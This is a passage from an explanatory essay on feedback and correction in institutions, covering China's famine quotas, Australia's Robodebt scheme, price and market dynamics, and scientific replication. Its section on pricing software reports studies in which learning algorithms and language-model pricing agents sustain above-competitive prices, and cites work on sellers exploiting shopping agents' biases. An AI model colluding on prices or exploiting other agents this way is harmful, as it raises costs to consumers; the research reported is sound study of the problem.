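Politics lengthened the delays. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who would have estimated the 1959 harvest. A committee of about seven people made nearly all decisions about quotas, and Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six times a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders of a possible famine, but they did not reduce the quotas. Deaths peaked early in 1960, and the government began to respond systematically only that summer. It had been setting aside 4 to 5 million tons of grain a year for natural disasters, but did not send large amounts to the countryside until 1961.

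### Inspecting, or waiting for complaints

A government that wants to find its own officials' mistakes can look for them or wait for someone to complain. In a study of how the US Congress oversees government agencies, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) called these methods police patrols and fire alarms. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes patrols as the mundane work of routinely finding out what is working and what isn't. Congress tends to avoid this work, which takes time and wins few votes, whereas a fire alarm makes headlines. Relying on complaints isn't necessarily negligent, because the people affected by an agency watch it anyway, without using Congress's time or money.

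Whether inspections or complaints find more errors depends on the kind of error. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions about benefits, wrongly refusing 300 people who qualify and paying 200 who don't. Inspectors who recheck a random 5% of decisions, and always recognise a mistake, will find about 15 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful payments. If one in five of the people wrongly refused complains, and the office investigates properly, complaints will uncover 60 wrongful refusals. If complaining is so tedious that only one in fifty does, they will uncover six. Complaints therefore find more wrongful refusals than inspections do when the share of victims who complain is larger than the share of decisions that inspectors check.

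Complaints probably won't uncover any of the wrongful payments, because the people who received the money have no reason to report them. Complaints also miss errors that the victims don't know about. Only the random inspection gives an estimate of the overall error rate. It found 25 errors in 500 decisions, which suggests that about 5% of all decisions are wrong.

An agency can affect how many complaints it receives, and a fall in complaints may only mean that complaining has become harder. *Going the Extra Mile* studied the sudden relocation of the centre that took complaints about the police in Chicago. The extra time and trouble deterred people from reporting misconduct, especially those who had gone to the police for help. According to the study's model, a higher burden would reduce the rate of upheld allegations about failure to provide a service but increase the rate for violations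 of constitutional rights.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme set off alarms for years before it stopped. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover benefits from people whom it suspected of having under-reported their wages, going back to 2010–11. An official investigation report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), describes how the automated process worked:

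1. Take the person's wages for the whole tax year from the tax office's records.
2. Divide them by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. Compare the average with the wages that the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, invite the person to show that they did not under-report.
5. If they don't show this, demand repayment of the benefits attributed to the difference.

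Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then studies for the other half, living on benefits and correctly reporting no wages. Her wages for the year are $13,000, which averages to $500 a fortnight, so the process counts $500 of unreported wages in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (an invented rate), she gets a demand for $2,600 that she does not owe.

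Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the public inquiry into the scheme, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for many people without standard full-time jobs, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. The fifth step made the error worse by treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who had lost their payslips could end up with the same debt as someone who had hidden wages.

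The robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of about $4,000 per person. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

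Many people warned that the scheme was inaccurate or unlawful:

| When | Warning or check | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | In March 2015 Cabinet ministers approve a proposal that mentions neither averaging nor the legal problem |
| Late 2016 | Critics call the debts inaccurate and possibly unlawful | The department pauses the scheme in January 2017 to improve how it runs |
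| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, examines the scheme | In April he finds that it complies with the law, and it resumes |
| 2018 | The head of the Department of Human Services raises concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with its chief lawyer | The scheme continues |
| While the scheme ran | An appeals tribunal rejects averaging in numerous individual cases | The scheme continues |
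| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging do not comply with the law | In November the government stops raising debts solely from averages |

The scheme ended more than four years after it began and almost three years after the public criticism. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It also promised to repay what it had collected.

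A public inquiry followed, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Australia's financial regulator, APRA, summarised it in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), which quotes the commissioner as saying that four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, had failed to present "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". They failed for different reasons. The Ombudsman had started an investigation on its own initiative, but relied on the departments for documents and explanations. According to the Royal Commission, officials first left out the 2014 advice, then supplied it but falsely said it concerned a different design. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared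 the other four people it had investigated.

The tribunal often reached the right answer, but its rulings settled individual debts and left the rule in place, because nothing connected them to the slower control loop that could revise it. The department was applying averaging to hundreds of thousands of people, so even a few rulings against the method should have prompted a review. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address this gap. The Commission called for the departments to set up systems that bring significant rulings to senior officials, and for the tribunal's successor to publish important first-instance decisions on social security.

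Legal channels finally stopped the scheme. The Solicitor-General's advice concerned the method itself, and the class action covered many debts at once, so the department couldn't deal with either by cancelling a single debt. *Department of Human Services*, a collection of articles from The Conversation, credits the remedy to legal aid combined with community activism, journalism and political scrutiny. Elections did little to stop the scheme. The governing coalition won two while the scheme was running, in 2016 and 2019, and the change of government in 2022 led to the Royal Commission, not the end of averaging.

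### Accountability sinks

Dan Davies calls an arrangement an accountability sink when the people affected by a decision can't reach anyone able to change it. The economist J. Bradford DeLong, reviewing Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine* for Project Syndicate, describes these sinks as places where things clearly go wrong but there is no one to blame, and where the system can't detect or correct the problem. Davies accepts that large organisations have to delegate. He recommends strong feedback, which means amplifying the most important outside signals and keeping enough capacity to act on them in time.

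Both cases partly fit this description. A Robodebt recipient could reach a tribunal member, who could cancel the debt but not change the method. The Royal Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to pass on what they learned and for managers to respond to it. In China, villagers could appeal to a local leader, who could not lower the quota.

But some people at the top did have the information. Peng told other leaders about the danger in person, and they did not believe him or did not want to. In Australia, officials knew about the legal advice and kept it from people who might have acted on it. The Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion", and investigators could identify individuals who were responsible. These cases fit Levi's objection about power better than the idea of a system with no one to blame. Still, a problem is easier to hide when the people it harms can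 reach only officials who can't change the rule.

In her Niskanen Center essay, Levi accepts that sinks can form but points to another cause. Agencies that fear lawsuits write regulations to protect themselves, and these regulations also shut out feedback. She thinks removing such rules would do more good than improving communication. In Robodebt, though, lawsuits helped, and the rule that needed removing was one the department had adopted to save money.

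Some sinks also serve a purpose. If a local official can't change a quota or a tax bill, nobody gains by bribing or threatening him. Such a sink is much less dangerous if he can still send the case to someone who can change the rule and has to answer within a fixed time.

### From the paper form to the classifier

Robodebt was automated, but anyone could check its central calculation, a division, by hand. Machine learning produces categories that are much harder to check. Farrell and Fourcade describe it as a successor to the paper form, and call the result "high-tech modernism". The older bureaucracy sorted people into a few broad categories that stayed the same for years, whereas a learned classifier can use thousands of narrow ones and keep revising them as people respond. Their example is Netflix, which assigns each viewer to one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and may move them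 after every film.

Such a classifier loses less detail than a form does. One that used wages for each fortnight could have distinguished the student from someone who was hiding income. But people find it harder to object to a classifier's decisions. Until the 1970s, many American lenders avoided whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, and anyone who looked at a map could see the pattern and organise against it. This practice was replaced by credit scores, which gave each applicant a separate number from a calculation that few people understood, and collective protest became harder. Farrell and Fourcade argue that machine learning makes protest harder still, because even the specialists who built a system may be unable to explain how it works.

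Their examples come mostly from lenders and online platforms, so it is uncertain how far the argument applies to a welfare office, which may have to give reasons and allow appeals. Robodebt also shows that making an error visible isn't enough to stop it. Critics had identified the problem with averaging by the end of 2016, and the scheme continued for almost three more years. Still, the critics could explain the error to a journalist in a sentence, which would be much harder with a classifier that weighs hundreds of factors.

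The Royal Commission recommended that governments tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and provide a clear path to review. It also recommended that they make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Audits matter because figures on appeals are easy to misread. Suppose an automated system refuses 20,000 applications, 2,000 of them wrongly. If 200 of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 100 of the others, and the tribunal decides every case correctly, it reverses two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, even though only 10% of all refusals were wrong.

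If the agency then makes appeals more difficult and both groups appeal one-fifth as often, the tribunal still reverses two-thirds of the appeals. The number of reversals falls from 200 to 40, and the agency can report an 80% improvement although it has made as many mistakes as before. Suppose an auditor drew 500 refusals at random, including ones that were never appealed, and had someone decide them again from the original evidence. The auditor would find about 50 errors both before and after the change.

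## Markets: prices, entry and bankruptcy

Markets need far less paperwork than a tax office, which uses forms and inspectors to find out what is going on and appeals to find out what it got wrong. A baker who sells out by ten every morning can raise his price or bake more without reporting to anyone. If he keeps misjudging what people want, he runs out of money.

Markets contain two loops. In the fast one, sellers change their prices in response to shortages and surpluses, which can take days or fractions of a second. In the slow one, firms that suit the conditions grow while others shrink or close, which usually takes years.

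### How prices correct a shortage

Economists usually describe the fast loop as

dp/dt = a(D − S)

Here p is the price, D is the quantity buyers want at that price, S is the quantity sellers offer, and a is how strongly the price responds to a shortage. The controlled variable is the shortage, D − S, and the goal is zero. The price is the response, and a higher price reduces the shortage because buyers want less and sellers offer more.

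Suppose a town wants 120 − 10p crates of tomatoes a day and growers offer 10p crates, where p is the price in pounds. At £6, both amounts are 60 crates. Then a cannery opens and wants another 40 crates a day at any price. If a is 0.01, so that each crate of shortage raises the price by £0.01 a day, the price at first rises at £0.40 a day. Its distance from the new balance of £8 halves about every three and a half days.

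Nobody needs to know the equation, which only sums up what many sellers do when they run out early or have crates left over. It leaves out delay. If growers plant more because tomatoes are expensive today, their crops may all arrive together next season and push the price far below £8. The equation is also less reliable with several goods, because a change in one price can create a shortage of something else. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf built an imaginary economy with three goods in which prices that follow this rule cycle forever.

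### How firms gain and lose ground

Biologists and economists describe the slow loop with the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is firm i's market share, fᵢ is its fitness (the growth rate of its sales), and f̄ is the average fitness weighted by market share.

Suppose an old firm has 90% of a market and grows by 4% a year, while a new one has 10% and grows by 12%. The average growth rate, weighted by market share, is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8%. The new firm's share therefore rises at first by 0.1 × (12 − 4.8) = 0.72 percentage points a year, and the old firm's share falls by the same amount. At these growth rates, the new firm needs about 27 years to reach half of the market and another 27 to reach 90%.

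The equation also implies that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness between firms. Selection therefore slows as firms become more alike, unless different ones enter.

If "fitness" means whatever makes a firm grow, the equation is true by definition. To test whether a market selects well, researchers need a separate measure of how good a firm is. They usually choose productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. Suppose two firms of equal size produce 10 and 6 units per hour of work, for an average of 8. If the more productive firm expands to three-quarters of the industry, the average rises to 9, although neither firm has improved.

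*Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size* (Fukao, Kim and Kwon, 2026) cites a review from 2000 which found that roughly half of productivity growth in developed economies came from entry, exit and shifts of this kind between existing firms, and the rest from improvements inside firms. Closures can therefore raise a whole economy's productivity substantially, even if the bakeries that close learn nothing.

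Japan has been an exception, with studies finding that weak firms stay in business while productive ones shrink or leave. Fukao and colleagues examined financial records for an average of about 237,000 firms a year between 1999 and 2020. They found that mergers accounted for nearly half of the productivity loss from exits, because many of the productive firms that disappeared had joined another company. Labour productivity at the buyers tended to rise afterwards, so some of these exits may have done no harm.

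The slow loop also seems to be weakening elsewhere. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) found that jobs have moved between firms less since 2000 in all 19 European countries studied. A firm whose productivity rises now hires fewer extra workers than it once would have, so the loop's gain is lower. In France, *Productivity slowdown and firm demographics* (Alais and Scott, 2025) estimates that the replacement of old firms by new ones contributed a declining share of productivity growth between 2003 and 2022, although the firms that closed were still among the least productive.

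### Hayek and the planners

The economist Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central office could collect all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of that knowledge concerns passing circumstances, such as a ship with room for more cargo or an idle machine. In his best-known example, tin becomes scarce and its users respond to the higher price by using less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

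The price therefore conveys only the size of the shortage. This is usually an advantage, but a manufacturer who sees only that tin costs more can't tell whether to wait a month or redesign his cans.

Hayek was answering Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who had defended a form of socialism that kept prices. Lange proposed that a planning board should raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus. The board would follow the same equation as a market, so it would need to know about shortages but not about every ship and machine. Hayek objected that a board would change prices too rarely and would have to set them for broad categories of goods. In the 1960s Lange replied that a computer could now solve the equations in under a second. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later developed this argument in a response to Hayek, and more recent defenders of planning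 point to companies such as Walmart and Amazon, which move goods between their own warehouses by plan.

Faster computers answer the objection about calculation, but they don't help if the figures are false, as China's harvest figures were. Lange's proposal also replaces only the fast loop. Walmart plans internally, but it can go bankrupt, and its rivals can try ideas it has rejected. A planned economy needs another way to close bad factories and fund ideas the board considers foolish. A defender of planning could reply that market economies often protect failing firms too, and the Japanese studies partly support this reply.

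Hayek later described the market in the language of cybernetics. Lewis (2016), in *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice*, compared Hayek's drafts and published work and concluded that Hayek worked out his economics without cybernetics. It mattered more to his political philosophy. A market corrects mistakes by disappointing the people who made them, and Hayek used this to argue that ideas of social justice don't apply to its results. But even if a miner needs to learn that nobody wants his coal, a government can still decide how much of his lost income to replace. The economist Ulrich Witt, whom Lewis cites, objects that Hayek adopted the idea of negative feedback but ignored positive feedback without good reason.

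### Mobile phones and sardines

On 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen in Badagara, a town in Kerala, India, found no buyers for their sardines and threw them back into the sea. In two other towns within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to go home without enough fish, and sardines there cost nearly 10 rupees a kilogram. Fishermen at sea couldn't find out prices on shore, and they had time to visit only one market a day.

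Mobile phones changed this in three stages, as companies built towers along the coast. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, surveyed 300 fishing units at 15 beach markets every week from September 1996 to May 2001, so he could compare each region with those still without phones. The table gives averages from before and after service began in each region. Price variation is the standard deviation between markets as a percentage of the average price.

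| Region | Service began | Price variation before | Price variation after | Unsold catches before | Unsold catches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | January 1997 | 68% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| II | July 1998 | 55% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| III | May 2000 | 54% | 14% | 6% | 0% |

When phones reached region I, price variation in the other two regions fell only slightly. The size of the catch varied as much between places as before, so smaller disturbances can't explain the change. The fishermen's response did change. Practically all of them sold near home before phones, but afterwards 30% to 40% sold elsewhere on an average day.

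Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% and the consumer price fell by 4%. Boats with phones gained 184 rupees a day. Boats without them gained 97, partly because a large local catch no longer left them with unsold fish. Jensen notes in a footnote that a fully informed planner might have done even better, since two boats may pass each other on the way to markets they could have swapped.

Better information helped because the fishermen were free to act on it. A fisherman who must sell to a buyer he has borrowed from gains little from knowing that prices are double in the next town. Srinivasan and Burrell returned to the region in 2012 and conducted 80 formal interviews for *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015). They found no reason to reject Jensen's main result, but they attribute the fishermen's freedom to sell elsewhere to decades of organising and to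 cooperatives that lent money for equipment.

The phones also seem to have affected the slow loop. A World Bank blog post on a later study by Jensen and a co-author reports that after phones arrived, the number of boat builders fell from 59 to 23 in one region and from 48 to 19 in another. The number stayed the same where phones had not arrived. The proposed explanation is that fishermen began buying boats from better builders in other towns, although the study did not observe those purchases directly.

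### What prices miss

A price reflects only what buyers and sellers take into account. Suppose a tannery saves £10 a hide by emptying its waste into a river, and the waste costs a fishery downstream £30 a hide. The tannery can sell its leather for less than a cleaner rival, so it wins customers and grows faster. The slow loop then selects for pollution. A tax of £30 a hide would include the damage in the price, but someone would have to measure the damage first, and markets don't do this by themselves.

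In a bubble, people buy because the price is rising, so the fast loop has positive feedback. If each 1% rise in house prices attracts buyers who push prices up by another 0.5% the following month, an initial 1% rise grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2% in total. If they push prices up by 1.2% instead, each month's rise is larger than the last until buyers run out of money or credit. In experiments in the 1980s, the economist Vernon Smith and his colleagues produced bubbles with an asset whose expected dividends every trader knew, so bubbles don't require uncertainty about value.

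Large firms can also influence the rules that select them. A dominant company can lobby for a mandatory licence that small rivals can't afford, or buy a promising competitor before it becomes a threat. Its market share is then a less reliable measure of how good its products are.

### The flash crash and trading halts

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to a joint report by US regulators, a mutual-fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

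High-frequency traders, who trade by computer and hold shares or contracts only briefly, bought some of these contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If each contract changed hands ten more times, selling one would add eleven trades to the volume and lead the program to sell 0.99 more a minute later. With more resales than that, its sales would keep growing. The designers had used volume to judge how much the market could absorb, but it was a very poor guide in those minutes. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

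The futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover, which suggests buyers had needed time more than new information. The cause of the fall is still disputed. American prosecutors later charged a London trader who had placed large orders he intended to cancel, and the fund's order may have mattered less than the regulators thought.

American exchanges introduced automatic pauses for single shares soon afterwards. On 24 August 2015, these stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. Pauses worked worse in China, where exchanges began in January 2016 to pause trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a share index and to close for the day after a 7% fall. Once the first pause ended, investors rushed to sell before the second threshold, and this pushed the index towards it. The market closed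 early twice in four days, and the regulator suspended the rule. A halt doesn't break positive feedback if people sell because they expect the halt.

### Software that sets prices

Many shops and online sellers let software set their prices, and some of these programs learn from experience. A program using Q-learning estimates how much profit each price will bring in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another to improve its estimates. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues, published in 2020, in which Q-learning sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

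Evidence from German petrol stations supports the same conclusion. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), adopting pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had simply become better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too.

These results matter legally because illegal collusion normally requires an agreement. In one American case, people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then programmed their software to charge those prices. Sellers whose programs arrive at high prices without communicating generally break no law. One proposed test is to look for programs that punish a rival for cutting its price, but this would miss the high prices described in *Learning to Charge More*, which last without any punishment.

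Researchers now run similar experiments with large language models. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Competition should push the price down almost to cost. Among older learning programs, 20 of 21 pairings ended near this competitive price after ten million rounds. The 21 pairings exclude an algorithm called UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself.

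The language models' prices depended on how the researchers set up the models. Models that read the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Other models received only a summary and chose probabilities for different prices, which applied for the next block of 25 rounds. When a high price failed, these models lowered its probability for the next block, so their prices gradually fell towards the competitive price.

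Some mixed pairs settled into a cycle. One model kept its price high, and the other learned to charge slightly less. Occasionally, the higher-priced model cut its price briefly to win back customers. Both earned more than they would have by pricing near cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator can't judge such a seller from its instructions and underlying model alone. The regulator also has to find out what information the model receives and how often it acts.

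High prices may be less stable outside the laboratory, where sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that they are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the other, because the less patient seller has more reason to cut its price now and accept lower profits later.

### Markets of AI agents

Vernon Smith also ran a simpler experiment, published in 1962, in which people traded an imaginary good. Each buyer knew only the most he could pay, and each seller knew only the least he could accept, yet prices soon settled near the level where supply equalled demand. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models from early 2026. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade once a round for five rounds. In theory, they should have made six trades a round at $2.00.

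The table gives averages over ten runs for each model. Price dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. The last column is the share of the possible profit that traders made. Struski and colleagues do not give this share for Smith's experiment.

| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Profit made, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
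| People (Smith) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

The smallest model came closest to the human result. GPT-5.4 often improved its offers by only one cent at a time, so many rounds ended before buyers and sellers agreed on a price. Each trader held out for a better price, so they missed trades that would have benefited both sides. This kind of auction can work well without clever traders. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated traders who bid at random but never at a loss, and these traders captured nearly all of the possible profit.

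The comparison is limited because Struski and colleagues tested three models, all since overtaken by newer ones, and did not design the experiment to measure the effect of model size. It still bears on research into collusion, because if language models often fail to reach the competitive price even in an auction with 22 traders, a high price between two of them may partly reflect poor bargaining rather than collusion. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could make one seller cut its price and see whether the other retaliates or just matches the cut. This test would not detect high prices that sellers can sustain without punishing price cuts.

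AI agents can also be the customers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) introduced an open-source simulation in which agents for shoppers and businesses search, negotiate and trade. Researchers can use it to look for biases in the agents and ways to manipulate them. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work in which platforms and sellers learned separately, without any agreement, to exploit shopping agents' biases in ways that harmed consumers. Such biases would also affect the slow loop. If shopping agents tended to choose the first offer they received, the sellers with the fastest replies would grow, even if their goods were worse.

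## Scientific communities: review, replication and retraction

Scientists, like bakers in a market, have no central office telling them what to produce. They sense the world through experiments and observations. Reviewers help select which papers are published, funders and hiring committees help select who can continue doing research, and other scientists select again when they choose what to cite. Replication, which repeats a study with new data, can reveal mistakes, as can published criticism. A journal can also retract a paper to tell readers to stop relying on it.

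If review, replication and retraction form a control loop, the controlled variable is probably the share of false claims among those that scientists rely on. That share should stay low even though scientists make new mistakes every year. As in a market, a slower loop runs alongside this one. Laboratories that publish a lot and win grants train students who start their own laboratories, while other laboratories close.

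### Coordination without a centre

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained how scientists who choose their own problems can still work together by adjusting to each other's published results. He argued that if scientists were completely isolated, they would eventually run out of good problems and progress would stop. He compared their coordination to the invisible hand of a market. The argument resembles Hayek's, with published results in place of prices. Results carry much more information than prices, but they can be false.

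Mutual adjustment spreads false results as well as true ones, so fifty laboratories can be well coordinated and still all build on the same mistake. More communication can make this worse, since it sometimes leads a group to agree too early in formal models cited in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026).

A scientific community therefore also needs effective criticism, which the philosopher Helen Longino argued depends on four conditions. Critics need recognised places to publish. The community has to respond to criticism and change its beliefs when the criticism is good. Both sides need public standards to appeal to. And intellectual authority has to be roughly equal, so that nobody accepts or ignores a claim because of who made it. The tribunal in the Robodebt case gave critics a place to be heard, but the department didn't respond to its rulings.

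### How often results replicate

For a long time psychologists had few places to publish a failed replication. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) reports that one leading journal refused to print failed replications of studies it had published. The paper also cites an estimate that psychologists replicate less than 1% of their research.

For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 authors, replicated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Coordinators released the articles to volunteer teams in small batches so that nobody could pick from the whole year. A team usually repeated the last experiment in its article. It asked the original authors for materials and comments, and registered its plan publicly before it began.

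Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, meaning results that would be unlikely if there were no effect. Only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

A newer programme, SCORE, covered the social and behavioural sciences more widely. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Tyner and 291 co-authors, reports replications of 164 papers from 2009 to 2018. About 49% gave a significant result in the original direction, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Most of the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time, but they could still miss a much smaller real effect.

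Some of the drop is regression to the mean, as with the accident-prone junctions. Journals print mostly significant results, some of which are significant by luck, and those effects would shrink on a second try even if every scientist were careful. The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the old evidence with the new, which counts the original study in its own favour. The teams also completed replications only where they had the skills and money, for 164 of 1,500 eligible papers. These figures therefore don't support the claim that half of social science is false.

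SCORE also checked papers without collecting new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When researchers repeated the original analysis on 143 papers, 74% of the results were at least approximately the same. The figure was 91% for papers whose authors had shared both data and code. For each of another 100 papers, at least five analysts worked on the same data in their own way, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. Most of the rest were inconclusive or found no effect.

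Other scientists can often tell which results are weak. Two methods of collecting people's forecasts correctly predicted the outcomes of SCORE's replications 76% and 78% of the time. The community therefore already has much of the information needed for correction, but a reader who looks up the paper won't find it there.

### What happens after a result fails

A failed replication corrects something only if scientists stop relying on the original. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* examined citations to 98 of the articles from 2008. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced citations by 5% to 9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

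*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) found a clearer effect in a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate. Their citations fell by an average of 14% over 14 years, and the decline grew over time. On this estimate, a paper that would have had 50 citations in a year still gets 43. Few citing authors mention the replication, so attempts to dispute the original paper can't account for many of the citations.

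Scientists react more strongly to a retraction than to a failed replication. Clancy's review of the evidence, *Does Science Self-Correct?*, concludes that they quickly stop citing retracted work. Papers on similar topics lose citations too, mostly when the retraction casts doubt on the findings. One likely reason for the difference is that a retraction notice usually appears on the paper, while a failed replication appears somewhere else. Scientists also become more suspicious of an author's other work, especially if the author has a less prestigious record, so authority is less equal than Longino would like.

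Retractions usually come late. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions and found that the median time from publication to retraction ranged from weeks at some publishers to years at others. A paper cited ten times a year would have about one citation if it were retracted after five weeks, and 40 if it were retracted after four years. In rheumatology, the median was 18 months, and 31% of retractions took more than three years (*Retractions in Rheumatology*). Retractions for misconduct took longer than those for data errors. Retractions were no faster in 2020–2023 than in the decade before.

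The number of retractions is a poor guide to the number of bad papers. Elsevier has retracted about 4 papers in every 10,000 and Hindawi about 320. Oppenlaender notes that such differences reflect a publisher's willingness to act as well as the amount of misconduct. At ACM, a computing society, 98% of retractions relate to a single incident. ACM also keeps an archive of removed papers that the public can't see, so outsiders can't check what it removed or why. Replicating a random sample of papers gives a better estimate of the error rate, as auditing a random sample does for benefit decisions.

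### How careless methods spread

Even fast retractions would only correct papers. Smaldino and McElreath ask what happens to the methods that produce them, using a model of 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each laboratory has three characteristics:

- power W, the chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true
- effort e, between 1 and 100, which stands for how rigorous its methods are
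- a replication rate, the share of its studies that repeat earlier work

Effort takes time, so a rigorous laboratory starts fewer studies. At each time step, the chance of starting one is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Effort also reduces the false positive rate α, the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false:

α = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W)e)

In the model, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The table applies these rules to three laboratories that have a statistical power of 0.8 and do no replications. The first laboratory has the effort level that every laboratory starts with.

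| Effort | False positive rate | Studies in 1,000 steps | True findings published | False findings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 625 | 50 | 28 |
| 15 | 20% | 765 | 61 | 138 |
| 1 | 67% | 1,000 | 80 | 600 |

In the model, the most careless laboratory publishes 8.7 times as many papers as the most careful one. It even publishes more true findings, because a laboratory keeps its statistical power when it reduces its effort. It does harm because readers can't tell its 80 true findings from its 600 false ones.

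Selection happens at the end of each time step. The model picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one with the most credit from publications. The new laboratory inherits its parent's characteristics, occasionally with a small random change.

When statistical power can change, it rises until every study gives a positive result, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If an institution holds power at 0.8, effort falls instead and the share of false findings grows. Laboratories that happen to be slightly less careful publish more, so their methods spread without any laboratory deciding to lower its standards.

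Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, on terms that should have favoured careful work. Journals published every replication, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory lost 100 times the credit it had earned for a finding if that finding failed to replicate. The share of studies that were replications rose from 1% to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. Forcing every laboratory to devote half its studies to replication slowed the decline but did not stop it.

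A simpler version of the model, with only careful and careless laboratories, shows why. With enough replication, the careful laboratories score higher on average, but the highest scores go to a few careless ones that are lucky and never get caught. Each new laboratory copies the best of ten, so the top scores matter more than the average. Careless methods can therefore spread even when replication exposes false findings.

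The evidence from real science fits the model only partly. Biologists hired by France's national research organisation in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, and those hired in 2013 had 22, so competition to publish has probably increased. Across 44 reviews covering 1960 to 2011, the average chance that a study in the social and behavioural sciences would detect a small effect was 24%. This didn't improve despite decades of complaints, but it didn't get worse either, although the model might lead one to expect that it would. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the quality of research and the respect of colleagues also affect careers, and that in some fields this may be enough to keep standards up.

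They also deny that science has an invisible hand that turns self-interest into the best result for everyone. This conflicts with Polanyi less than it seems to, because he described how scientists choose problems, and that process could work well even while their methods got worse.

### AI as author and reviewer

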